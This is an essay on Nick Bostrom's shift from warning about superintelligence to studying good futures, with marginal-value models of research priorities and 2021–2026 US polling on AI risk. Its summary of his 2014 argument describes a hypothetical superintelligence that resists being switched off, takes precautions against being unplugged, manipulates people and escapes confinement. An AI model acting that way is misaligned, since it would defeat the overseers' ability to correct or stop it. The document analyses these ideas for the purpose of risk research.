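# Nick Bostrom's turn from the dangers of superintelligence to its benefits, and how public debate changes what is useful to study

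## Nick Bostrom and the warning he gave in 2014

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who writes about the long-term future of humanity. From 2005 to 2024 he directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University. His 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* described the danger of machines far more intelligent than people, and did more than any other book to bring that danger to public notice. In 2024 he published *Deep Utopia*, about life in a world where such machines have turned out well. Some readers took this to mean he had become more hopeful, but he told the journalist Tom Ough that there had been "no fundamental shift in my thinking" (*The Misfit Prodigy*, 2025). He said that the risks had seemed the urgent thing to explore in 2014, and that now it seemed time to explore the benefits as well.

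Bostrom defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, because it can only play chess. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, which is a lower standard than superintelligence. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a catastrophe that people survive but can never recover from also counts. Bostrom introduced that concept in 2002, as Khatchadourian recounts in the *New Yorker* profile *The Doomsday Invention* (2015). *Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. In 2014 Bostrom mostly wrote about the "control problem", which is slightly broader because it also includes ways of restraining a machine whose goals are wrong.

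### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom studied philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience before finishing a doctorate at the London School of Economics in 2000. In the 1990s he was also active among transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and other limits of the body. He described that background to Khatchadourian as "gung-ho techno-cheerleading". So he badly wanted AI to work when he began studying its dangers.

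In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur turned futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in the university's history. A small part of it funded the Institute at its start, paying for Bostrom and a few researchers for three years. They worked at first mainly on the ethics of human enhancement and moved towards AI in the early 2010s, as machine learning improved. In a retrospective that Ough quotes, Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first recruits, described this as the Institute's usual method. It would find a neglected topic, show that progress was possible, attract good people to it, and move on once the field could continue without its help.

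According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the Institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed the Institute on 16 April 2024. The statement attributes the closure to "administrative headwinds". Oxford gave a vague explanation about reviewing its research structures. Former staff told Ough that the faculty was slow and unsympathetic, but also that the Institute was often uncooperative. In January 2023 Bostrom had published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he made racist claims about intelligence. The university suspended him while it investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. According to Bostrom, Oxford said the email had nothing to do with the closure.

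### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom had set out to write a book about existential risks in general, with chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology. The chapter on AI kept growing until he pasted it into a new file, and that file became *Superintelligence*. Its central argument is a chain of four claims.

Bostrom thought machines might come to exceed human intelligence, but he gave no date. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, a short interview from September 2014, Bostrom (2014) cited his own survey of AI experts, whose median answer was even odds of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century, and stressed that it could come much sooner or much later. From there progress might be very fast. A machine that can design better machines could produce a successor that designs better ones still, a process that the statistician I. J. Good had named an "intelligence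 explosion". Bostrom also argued that superintelligence could arrive suddenly without this loop. He told Khatchadourian that the brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are almost identical, so researchers might work for decades to match a mouse and then a chimpanzee, alarm nobody, and find themselves one step away from something radically superintelligent. These are forecasts, and surveys of experts are weak support for them. But the claim is modest, because a fair chance of such machines is enough to make preparation worthwhile.

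Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, there is no reason to assume that a machine able to outthink people would also treat them well. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Bostrom gave the human example of psychopaths, who are often good at reading other people's minds and use the skill to manipulate them. However, the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which goals engineers are likely to produce, so an optimist can accept it and still expect engineers to produce decent ones.

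Bostrom argued that most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and better technology, and harder to achieve if the agent pursuing them is switched off. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis. His example is a superintelligent agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. It would have reason to kill people, even without hating them, because they might turn it off and because it could make their atoms into paperclips. Bostrom held that most final goals would lead to the destruction of humanity if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully. His argument depends on there being a single, very powerful agent with a fixed aim, and critics have since questioned this. Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risk, told Ough that AI now seems to be heading towards many systems instead of one that breaks out and takes over. But Baum was reluctant to call the older forecast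 a mistake, because the technology could change direction again.

So people must solve the control problem before the first superintelligence exists. Bostrom argued that they could not rely on pulling the plug, because a superintelligence would expect them to try and would take precautions. He added that it could get people to act for it even if it had no body. People could not take the invention back either: "We're not very good at uninventing things", he says in Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*. The worry is greatest if control takes longer to solve than AI itself. Bostrom opens the book with a fable about this, in which sparrows go looking for an owl's egg to raise as a helper and put off learning how to tame owls until they have one.

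Bostrom told Fitch that confining the machine or keeping secrets from it was at best an extra precaution. The main task was to give it the right motives, so that it would be safe even if it escaped. He thought it would be impossible to write out everything people value, with all the trade-offs, and get it right on the first attempt. He preferred what he called indirect normativity, in which the designers specify a procedure instead of a list of values. They might ask the AI to work out what people would have wanted if they had been wiser and had thought about the question for 40,000 years.

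In 2014 Bostrom spent little time on whether to build such machines. He called the question "somewhat idle" because too many people in too many fields had strong reasons to make the next small advance. In the book's preface, he wrote that superintelligence is quite possibly the most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced and that, whether people succeed or fail, "it is probably the last challenge we will ever face" (quoted in Oxford Martin School, 2014).

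### What the book was for

Bostrom told Fitch that he had written to draw attention to the idea that success in AI might be the most important event in human history and might carry an existential risk. He also wanted to make some progress on the problem himself by breaking it into smaller ones and supplying concepts, so that other people could see specific research projects to take up. More generally, he hoped to give readers a realistic picture of humanity's future to help them decide where to direct scarce research effort.

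The interview dates from 2016 or soon after, since Fitch refers to Robin Hanson's 2016 book as new. Bostrom already considered the first objective achieved, years before *Deep Utopia* and before chatbots made AI a common topic of conversation. He said the area no longer needed more attention or concern, and that the challenge was to channel the concern constructively.

The field had been very small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) counted about five people doing technical research on how to keep smarter-than-human AI beneficial, counting some people as fractions. Haggstrom (2014), a research mathematician who discussed the book on his blog, thought the number of serious researchers barely reached two digits. Both counts are rough, come from people close to the field, and cover only work on superintelligence, but even a large error would leave a tiny group. Haggstrom also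 quotes a footnote in which Bostrom predicts that if the field becomes fashionable, "it will undoubtedly be flooded with mediocrities and cranks".

Bostrom's case for working on control relied heavily on these numbers. He told The Register (2015) that more world peace would be great, but that it was hard to see how three extra people or an extra million dollars would make a material difference to it. In control research they would. His argument was about marginal value, the good done by the next unit of work on a problem. This can be higher for a neglected problem than for a more important one that many people already work on. According to notes of a conversation with him published by Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organisation, he also thought funders might do better to pick capable people than promising projects.

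He applied similar reasoning to his own writing. In 2015 he told Khatchadourian that people said more about the risks than the upsides partly because there was more to say about the risks, and maybe because describing the pitfalls was more useful than working out how to furnish "the great palace a thousand years from now."

### The first reception

*Superintelligence* reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, which surprised people because Bostrom's prose is dense. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also recommended it and said he could not understand how people failed to see the size of the challenge. Sam Altman, who then ran a start-up accelerator and later led OpenAI, wrote that it was the best thing he had seen on the topic. The Future of Humanity Institute published endorsements from the astronomer Martin Rees, the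 physicist Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell was the only established AI researcher among these admirers. Although their praise is good evidence that the book won attention among powerful people, it does little to show that its argument was sound.

Many people who worked in AI were unimpressed by Bostrom's warning. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher, thought the debate was religion in disguise. An Oxford academic who had collaborated with Bostrom told the Financial Times that runaway superintelligence was not among the ten worst threats to humanity and was a problem for the second half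 of the century.

Most of these objections are about timing. Etzioni granted that the field would one day have to face the deep questions, but he attributed much of the disagreement to time scales. He thought nobody responsible would predict anything remotely like AI within five to ten years. Those ten years ended in 2025, and the objection looks weaker now than it did then. It also did not refute the rest of Bostrom's argument. Geoffrey Hinton, a central figure in the development of deep learning, expected AI no sooner than 2070 when he talked with Bostrom at the Royal Society in 2015, but he still saw little hope of controlling it, because less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

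Researchers' attitudes were already shifting. Some years earlier, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had convened AI researchers at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term consequences of their work, and most had doubted that an intelligence explosion was worth worrying about. In January 2015, Tegmark hosted a meeting in Puerto Rico that ended in an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk pledged ten million dollars for AI safety research, and academics applied for the money. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that the interest came after "long years when nobody else seemed to pay attention", and he was not sure whether the interest or the neglect was less abnormal.

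He also had worries about the new interest. Researchers who had begun to think about ethics were mostly thinking about privacy, unemployment and driverless cars, and he feared that these topics would displace concern for the longer term. He also discussed with Fitch the danger that AI developers who felt that others were portraying them as villains might unite in denying that any risk existed. He thought this had not happened yet.

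### Chronology to 2026

After the Institute closed, Bostrom founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, where he is principal researcher, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. A 2026 interview, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, still introduces him as the leader of the Oxford institute, two years after it closed.

| Date | Work or event |
|---|---|
| 1998 | "How Long Before Superintelligence?" |
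| 2002 | "Existential Risks" |
| 2003 | "Astronomical Waste" |
| 2005 | The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford |
| 2008 | "Letter from Utopia"; *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited with Milan Ćirković |
| 2012 | "The Superintelligent Will" |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* |
| 2019 | "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" |
| 2020 | The Faculty of Philosophy freezes the Institute's hiring and fundraising |
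| 2021 | "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", with Carl Shulman |
| 2022 | "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society", with Carl Shulman |
| 27 March 2024 | *Deep Utopia* |
| 16 April 2024 | The Institute closes |
| 2024 | "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host", a working paper |
| 2026 | A paper on when to build superintelligence |

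## The argument for changing the subject

In November 2023, some months before *Deep Utopia* came out, Bostrom gave his main reason for turning to the benefits of AI. Florence Read, interviewing him for the British online magazine UnHerd, asked whether he regretted having focused on risk. He answered "Yeah", then explained that there had been a "deficit for decades". He said it should have been obvious that AI would eventually succeed and that controlling it would be hard, yet about 10,000 people were building AI and "like five or something" were thinking about control. Now people recognised the problem, he said, so there was "less need now maybe to add more to the sort of concern bucket". UnHerd left this exchange out of its edited text, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, reproduced it from a transcript.

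Mowshowitz found the "Yeah" puzzling, because the rest of the answer implies that Bostrom was right to raise the alarm in 2014 and for years afterwards. Bostrom gave a reason to stop adding to the warnings, but it is hard to see why it should make him regret the earlier ones.

In 2024 Bostrom also criticized the other side of the debate, telling Kirkus Reviews in *Bostrom takes a playful dive into utopia* that discussion of future technology had been "stuck at a very superficial level". People would talk about unemployment and retraining, then conclude that AI was bad or that technology was good. Hardly anyone asked what people should want if things went well.

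His reason cannot fully explain why he started the book. According to Kirkus Reviews, he had worked on it for six years, so he began in about 2018, well before chatbots made AI a political issue. He had not planned a full book, saying that it "kind of forced itself to be written." But he had already told Fitch that the area no longer needed more attention, so he may have had an early version of the argument in mind.

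### The argument in five steps

Bostrom made these remarks in interviews and did not set them out formally. Put together, they come to roughly this:

1. The next unit of work on a problem does less good the more work people have already done on it.
2. Work on the risks of AI has grown greatly.
3. Work on good outcomes, meaning research on what a future with safe superintelligence should be like and how to choose among such futures, has not kept pace.
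4. Such work is useful before superintelligence arrives.
5. So someone placed like Bostrom now does more good by working on good outcomes.

The conclusion follows from the other four claims only if the difference in neglect is large enough to outweigh any difference in importance.

Bostrom does not claim that the risk is now small. He told UnHerd that AI was "more dangerous than most people have realised" and that concern should be slightly higher than it was, though he had begun to worry that it might overshoot. In *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, a later, undated conversation, Raskin asked whether he felt lucky that his subject had become so prominent. Bostrom replied that it would have been better if his warnings had turned out to be false, and called researchers' current difficulties with alignment "an unfortunate vindication".

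Bostrom does not claim that most people should change subject. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, he said that somebody should probably ask what comes after success, but that people should spend most of their time making sure they reach it without destroying themselves first. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) assumes, rather than predicts, that people will develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of it.

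Bostrom's remarks in 2023 were also about concern over AI rather than research on it. A society can worry a great deal about AI and still have few people who know how to control it. He had made this distinction himself with Fitch, adding that alignment research still had to grow and recruit very good people. So his argument is strongest against writing another book of warnings, and much weaker against technical work on control.

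Even the narrower claim about warnings is open to dispute. Bostrom told UnHerd that technical progress was the main cause of the change in public debate, because people had seen how much each version of GPT improved on the last. If he is right, concern will keep rising whether or not he adds to it. Mowshowitz agreed that growing capabilities would increase concern, but denied that it would rise far enough if people stopped giving warnings. He also feared that people would worry about the wrong dangers unless somebody kept pointing to the right ones.

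### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Bostrom's reasoning follows a method that is common in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways to do the most good with limited time and money. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by a careers-advice organisation in that movement, splits the good done by one more person or dollar into three factors:

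- Importance, or scale: how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
- Tractability, or solvability: what fraction of the problem people would solve if they doubled the resources going into it.
- Neglectedness: by what percentage one more person or dollar increases those resources.

Multiplying a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the marginal value of work on it, which is the good done per extra person or dollar. One extra person increases a field of five people by 20%, and a field of a thousand by 0.1%. If the two problems are equally important and tractable, the person does 200 times as much good in the smaller field.

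Critics object that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight. Neglect has no merit in itself, and people neglect many questions because nobody can make progress on them. Neglectedness is a good guide only if doubling the resources solves about the same fraction of a problem whether the field is small or large. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* also reports that 80,000 Hours itself urges caution about the results, because people can rarely estimate the factors accurately.

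Some evidence supports that regularity. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. He inferred that each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress, which is called a logarithmic return. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, reached the same conclusion from theory before he had read Rescher.

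His explanation starts with a field that contains many separate problems. Some take a month to solve, some a year and some ten years, with roughly as many at each level of difficulty. Harder problems are no more valuable on average than easier ones. If researchers solve the easy problems first, each new level takes about ten times as much work as the one before and yields roughly the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt then ran a simple simulation in which researchers cannot tell which of 100 problems are easy and work on all of them at once. The rate of return after 1,000 units of effort was about a quarter of the rate after 200 units. Under the logarithmic rule it would be a fifth, so not knowing which problems are easy changes the result only a little.

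Drug development fits the pattern too, since US approvals of new drugs have risen roughly in a straight line while spending has grown exponentially. Cotton-Barratt grants that this may be only partly because researchers are running out of easy discoveries. He also says the rule is least reliable at the very beginning and end of a field.

### A worked example

Suppose the total value of the work in a field is w × ln(n), where w is how much the field matters and n is the number of workers. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount each time n doubles, so the next worker adds about w/n. Suppose also that risk matters 20 times as much as good outcomes, so w is 20 for risk and 1 for good outcomes. The numbers of workers below are invented.

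| Workers on risk | Workers on good outcomes | Next worker on risk adds | Next worker on good outcomes adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 976 | 49 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If risk matters 20 times as much as good outcomes and each field has five people, a newcomer does 20 times as much good by working on risk. Once risk has a thousand workers and good outcomes have 25, a newcomer does twice as much good by working on good outcomes, even if everyone still thinks risk matters 20 times as much. However, this result depends on how much more risk matters. There are now 40 times as many people working on risk, so anyone who thinks it matters more than 40 times as much should still advise the newcomer to work on risk.

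The last line of the table shows the best way to divide the same 1,025 people, which moves only 24 of them from risk to good outcomes. That would nearly double the number of people studying good outcomes and leave about 95% of the total working on risk. This fits Bostrom's remark that most of our time should go to getting there safely. It also means that his argument can justify his own change of subject without justifying one for most of his readers.

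The comparison depends as much on how quickly returns diminish as on how much more risk matters. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate contributors to research fields and found logarithmic growth in mature fields but something closer to a square root in new ones. Under a square-root rule, returns still diminish as a field grows, but more slowly. If both fields in the example follow that rule, the next worker on risk does about three times as much good as the next worker on good outcomes, and risk only has to matter a little over six times as much to stay ahead. Both fields are young, so the square-root rule may fit them better. It is fairly safe to say that returns diminish, but whether they have diminished enough to justify changing the subject depends on a curve that nobody has measured for AI risk.

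### Survival multiplied by quality

The table treats the values of the two kinds of work as if they add up, but each depends on the other. A plan for a good future is worthless if nobody survives to carry it out, and survival does less good if the future is bad. A better model multiplies the chance of survival, p, by the quality of the future if people survive, q, measured from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best future people could feasibly reach.

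If the probability of survival, p, and the quality of the future if we survive, q, are both 0.5, raising either by one percentage point adds 0.005 to the expected value of the future. If p is only 0.1, raising p by a point still adds 0.005, but raising q by a point adds only 0.001, because there is only a one in ten chance that anyone will be alive to benefit. So a pessimist about survival has reason to keep working on risk even after many others have joined the field. Some of the disagreement about Bostrom's advice may be disagreement about p.

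Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by William MacAskill and Philip Trammell, uses the same multiplication in a much fuller argument. Forethought is a research group that studies how to prepare for very capable AI. In the paper's illustrative example, the chance of survival is 80% and the quality of the surviving future is 10%. Raising quality by one percentage point then does eight times as much good as raising the chance of survival by one point. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) uses the same figures to show that removing all risk to survival would gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%.

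The argument depends almost entirely on the low figure for quality. Someone who expects a future with safe superintelligence to be excellent by default might put that figure at 0.9. With survival at 80%, removing all the risk would gain 18% of the best possible value, and perfecting the future would gain 8%. Forethought replies that a world like ours without its obvious flaws might still be far worse than the best one, because only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. That may be true, but it is as much a claim about ethics as about AI, and people who highly value ordinary comforts and freedoms will not accept it easily.

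The line between survival and flourishing also depends on definitions. Forethought counts a future as survival unless its value is within a tenth of a percentage point of zero. Bostrom told UnHerd that existential risk includes being permanently locked into some "radically suboptimal state". A future permanently stuck at 1% of the value that was possible might therefore count as low-quality survival for Forethought and as an existential catastrophe for Bostrom. Some of the work on flourishing that MacAskill and Trammell call neglected would count as work on existential risk under Bostrom's definition.

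Forethought also argues that the chance of survival (p) and the value of the future if we survive (q) tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and reaches 19% of the best possible value if it survives, while a badly run one has a 38% risk and reaches 1%. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. The expected value of the future they saved is only 1.9% of the best possible, not the 10% they would have assumed beforehand. MacAskill and Trammell accept that other correlations could point the opposite way, but think this one is stronger.

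They ultimately estimate that poor futures are about 100 times as large a problem as failure to survive and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. They conclude that the two kinds of work deserve roughly similar priority. They offer the numbers as rough guesses, so the estimate shows that work on good outcomes could be as valuable as work on risk, but doesn't settle which is better.

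### Neglect and tractability of good outcomes

The evidence that work on good outcomes has lagged is weaker than the evidence that work on risk has grown. Bostrom was giving his impression of a debate he knows well. Forethought reports that even among people who take superintelligence seriously, far fewer work on the quality of the future than on survival, and it expects the gap to last. People do not want to die, so they will spend more on safety as the dangers become clearer. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion to cut a tenth of a percentage point from the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. No similar self-interest motivates spending on questions such as how to use resources outside the solar system.

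A sceptic could answer that the subject is neglected only if it is defined narrowly. Philosophers and theologians have written about the good life for millennia. Bostrom himself told Clearer Thinking about an essay John Maynard Keynes wrote almost a century ago on what people would do all day once they hardly needed to work. Businesses also have an incentive to supply many of AI's benefits. There is still little work on how to choose among very different futures when the usual limits on technology and labour have gone.

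Such work may be scarce because it is difficult. Forethought says that if its case fails, it is probably because the work is not tractable enough. Public demand for survival makes that cause less neglected, but it also makes it easier to mobilise people and money for it. A single company or foundation can pay for alignment research, but setting rules on the rights of digital minds (AI systems or simulated brains that may have moral status) requires legislation, and perhaps treaties. Even after decades of work on AI, Bostrom still felt "very in the dark" in 2024 and found it hard to tell what makes things better or worse, according to The Decoder's *AGI could end humanity in more subtle ways*.

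### Whether the work can wait

Someone could accept all this and still say that people should wait to think about good futures until they have built superintelligence safely, because they would then have far better help. Bostrom's own proposal of indirect normativity gives this view some support, since it would leave much of the thinking to the AI.

One reason not to wait, he told Clearer Thinking, is that if things go well, some group will have to decide what people want from the future. That group might be a few people in an AI laboratory, a government, or a process that includes all of humanity. Their answer may depend on the attitude they bring, and he did not want them to fall back on the first idea that came to mind. He said the book's "secret purpose" was to give such a group something to read beforehand. Handing the question to an AI would not avoid this, because people would still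 have to choose the procedure it follows. But the book helps only if the right people read it and think better because of it, which nobody can test in advance.

Bostrom had also given Fitch a different reason. He said his own work on risk came from a sense that the future could be so good that people should take every precaution not to lose it. He found this sense hard to convey, and thought that if more people shared it, they might find the patience and motivation to get there safely. If that is right, work on good outcomes raises p as well as q. But it could also lower p if attractive pictures of the future make people impatient to reach it.

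Timing is a serious problem for Forethought too. Work on questions that arise late in the development of AI is more likely to turn out irrelevant, and AI systems will be able to do more of it themselves. AI safety took many years to become a field, and superintelligence might arrive before another field could form. In August 2025, MacAskill and Trammell thought the work looked comparatively better if AGI was at least three years away. They add that the work can still have a lot of value after a 90% discount, and that some decisions come early. Developers are already choosing which values to give their AI systems, and rules on asteroid mining could set a precedent for much larger claims in space.

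This answer works best where people are making decisions now. That includes the moral status of digital minds, which Bostrom told UnHerd should move from philosophy seminars to mainstream debate. It works less well for what people would do all day in a world without work, a question that takes up much of *Deep Utopia*, because people living in such a world would have plenty of time to think about it. Bostrom told Raskin that anyone who wants to contribute may have only a brief window between when an issue emerges and when it is settled. His advice therefore favours some questions about good outcomes much more than others.

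### When more workers do not mean less value

Returns may not diminish smoothly if a field has to reach some threshold before it achieves anything. Bostrom told UnHerd that people might need to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence on the first try. If 90% of a solution is no better than none, the thousandth worker could matter more than the fifth. Cotton-Barratt excludes such cases from his rule, which does not apply when one discovery is far more valuable than the next.

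However, the curve is smooth again when researchers don't know where the threshold is. In his earlier work on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt argued that the *expected* return on a single problem is often roughly logarithmic as well. Suppose a solution needs somewhere between 10 and 100,000 workers, and every tenfold range in between is equally likely. Each doubling of the workforce then adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. At 1,000 workers, one more adds about 0.01 percentage points. If researchers then learned that 1,000 people were not quite enough but 1,100 certainly would be, the next worker would add about one percentage point, roughly a hundred times more. A crowded field can therefore become the best place to work again when a solution is close.

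For a similar reason, people who expect superintelligence soon have more cause to keep studying its risks. If it arrives soon, researchers will have done less work on control by the time they need it, so each extra year of work matters more.

Returns can also increase for a while. A new field has no journals, jobs, funders or agreed questions, and the people who create these make those who come later more productive. Forethought describes how this happened with AI risk. MacAskill and Trammell once doubted that anyone could do much about it, when there was almost nowhere to work or donate apart from Bostrom's institute and MIRI. Then research clarified the problem, machine learning gave people real systems to study, and new organisations appeared. MacAskill and Trammell hope that work on good outcomes will develop in the same way. If they are right, the formula w/n understates what an early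 worker adds. But it may also understate the value of risk work, because better models let researchers test methods of control that used to be purely theoretical.

The best choice also depends on who the extra worker is. In the example with 1,000 people on risk and 25 on good outcomes, an average newcomer does twice as much good by choosing good outcomes. An engineer who is ten times as productive as that newcomer in control research, but only average at philosophy, does five times as much good by choosing risk. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that alignment is a technical problem for people who are good at mathematics and computer science, and that governance needs continuous effort by many people. In 2014 both still needed basic concepts, which he was particularly good at supplying. By 2024 he had less of an advantage in those fields, while work on good outcomes still needed basic concepts.

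But when someone as well known as Bostrom for warning of a danger turns to another subject, people may conclude that the danger has passed. After the 2023 interview, Jordan Chase-Young announced on Twitter that Bostrom regretted focusing on AI risk. Mowshowitz called the post "highly misleading", because most of the conversation had been about that risk. An unknown philosopher could change subject without being misread this way, but would probably have fewer readers. Forethought expects personal fit to be the deciding factor in many career choices. It says that people often find it hard to contribute to such an unformed field, and that many would do more good by staying with the better-developed work on existential risk.

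## How far awareness of AI risk has spread

Bostrom's case for turning to the benefits of superintelligence depends on the claim that people now recognise the danger of AI, but "recognise" could mean several things. One person may have heard that AI could destroy humanity and think the idea silly. Another may worry about it without being able to say how it would happen. An engineer may know the argument well and still work on making AI more capable. Hearing of the risk, worrying about it, understanding the argument and acting on it therefore need separate evidence.

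### The change in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nine years earlier, Stuart Russell had been the only established AI researcher among the well-known admirers of *Superintelligence*. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

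In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also started a series of scientific reviews, the latest of which is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In the same month as the summit, Bostrom told UnHerd why he was turning from the dangers of superintelligence to its benefits.

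Ordinary Americans' feelings also changed that year. Pew Research Center has asked them every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

| Year | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
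| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since. This fits poorly with Bostrom's explanation that people grew worried because they saw AI improve, since AI also improved greatly between 2023 and 2026.

Answers to other survey questions have changed more. Gallup and Bentley University found that nearly four in ten adults thought in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, but Semafor notes that the rise followed two years of improving attitudes. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University, reported in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April. None of these series shows worry rising steadily as AI improves. That gives some support to Mowshowitz, who doubted that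 better AI would produce enough concern if people stopped giving warnings.

### What Americans are worried about

Survey answers depend heavily on wording, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys. Roser used only surveys with random samples, which came from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos and covered between 1,320 and 3,488 adults each. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the margin varied widely, partly because many people choose a middle answer when they can. Strong views were nearly all negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

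Most of these questions are about AI in general, and someone can dislike AI because of jobs, schools or electricity bills without ever having thought about extinction. The same problem affects a widely reported result from a poll of 2,140 adults, which the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The AP's article on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about as many wanted the government to protect American workers, so it is unclear from the poll which worry explains the 64%.

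The question closest to Bostrom's subject comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September 2026 the pollsters asked 1,202 adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Quinnipiac's headline figure of 73% combines the first two groups.

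That total probably overstates how worried people are. The question contains both "could" and "potentially", so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly answer "somewhat concerned". The poll also followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents. The 38% who were very concerned are a better measure of serious worry, and that is still a very large number of people for an idea Feigenbaum called ridiculous in 2015. Other wordings also produce majorities. In a poll covered by Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. An older Quinnipiac poll, described in The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, asked people to choose whether AI would threaten or help humanity, and 54% chose "threaten" while 31% chose "help".

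It is harder to say how many people had heard of the risk before a pollster mentioned it. Only about 2% of those in the September poll gave no opinion about human survival, but some may have first met the idea in the question itself. Use of AI is better documented. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults had used a major AI tool by the summer of 2026, up from 50% in November 2024. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of American and British polls, describes awareness as rising but uneven. Most American adults have probably now come across the idea that AI might be dangerous, though nobody has measured this well.

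Nearly all these figures are American, and Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* also places Americans near the pessimistic end. These polls are good evidence for Bostrom's premise if it is about public opinion in the United States, but they are much weaker evidence about the rest of the world, which will also influence how people build and govern superintelligence.

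### How well the public understands the argument

In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Bostrom's argument in 2014 was mainly about machines acting on their own, so just over half of those polled were more worried about a different danger. Their worry is reasonable, since a malicious person with a powerful AI might do enormous damage. But Mowshowitz had feared that the public might worry about dangers other than the loss of control, and judging by these results, that has partly happened.

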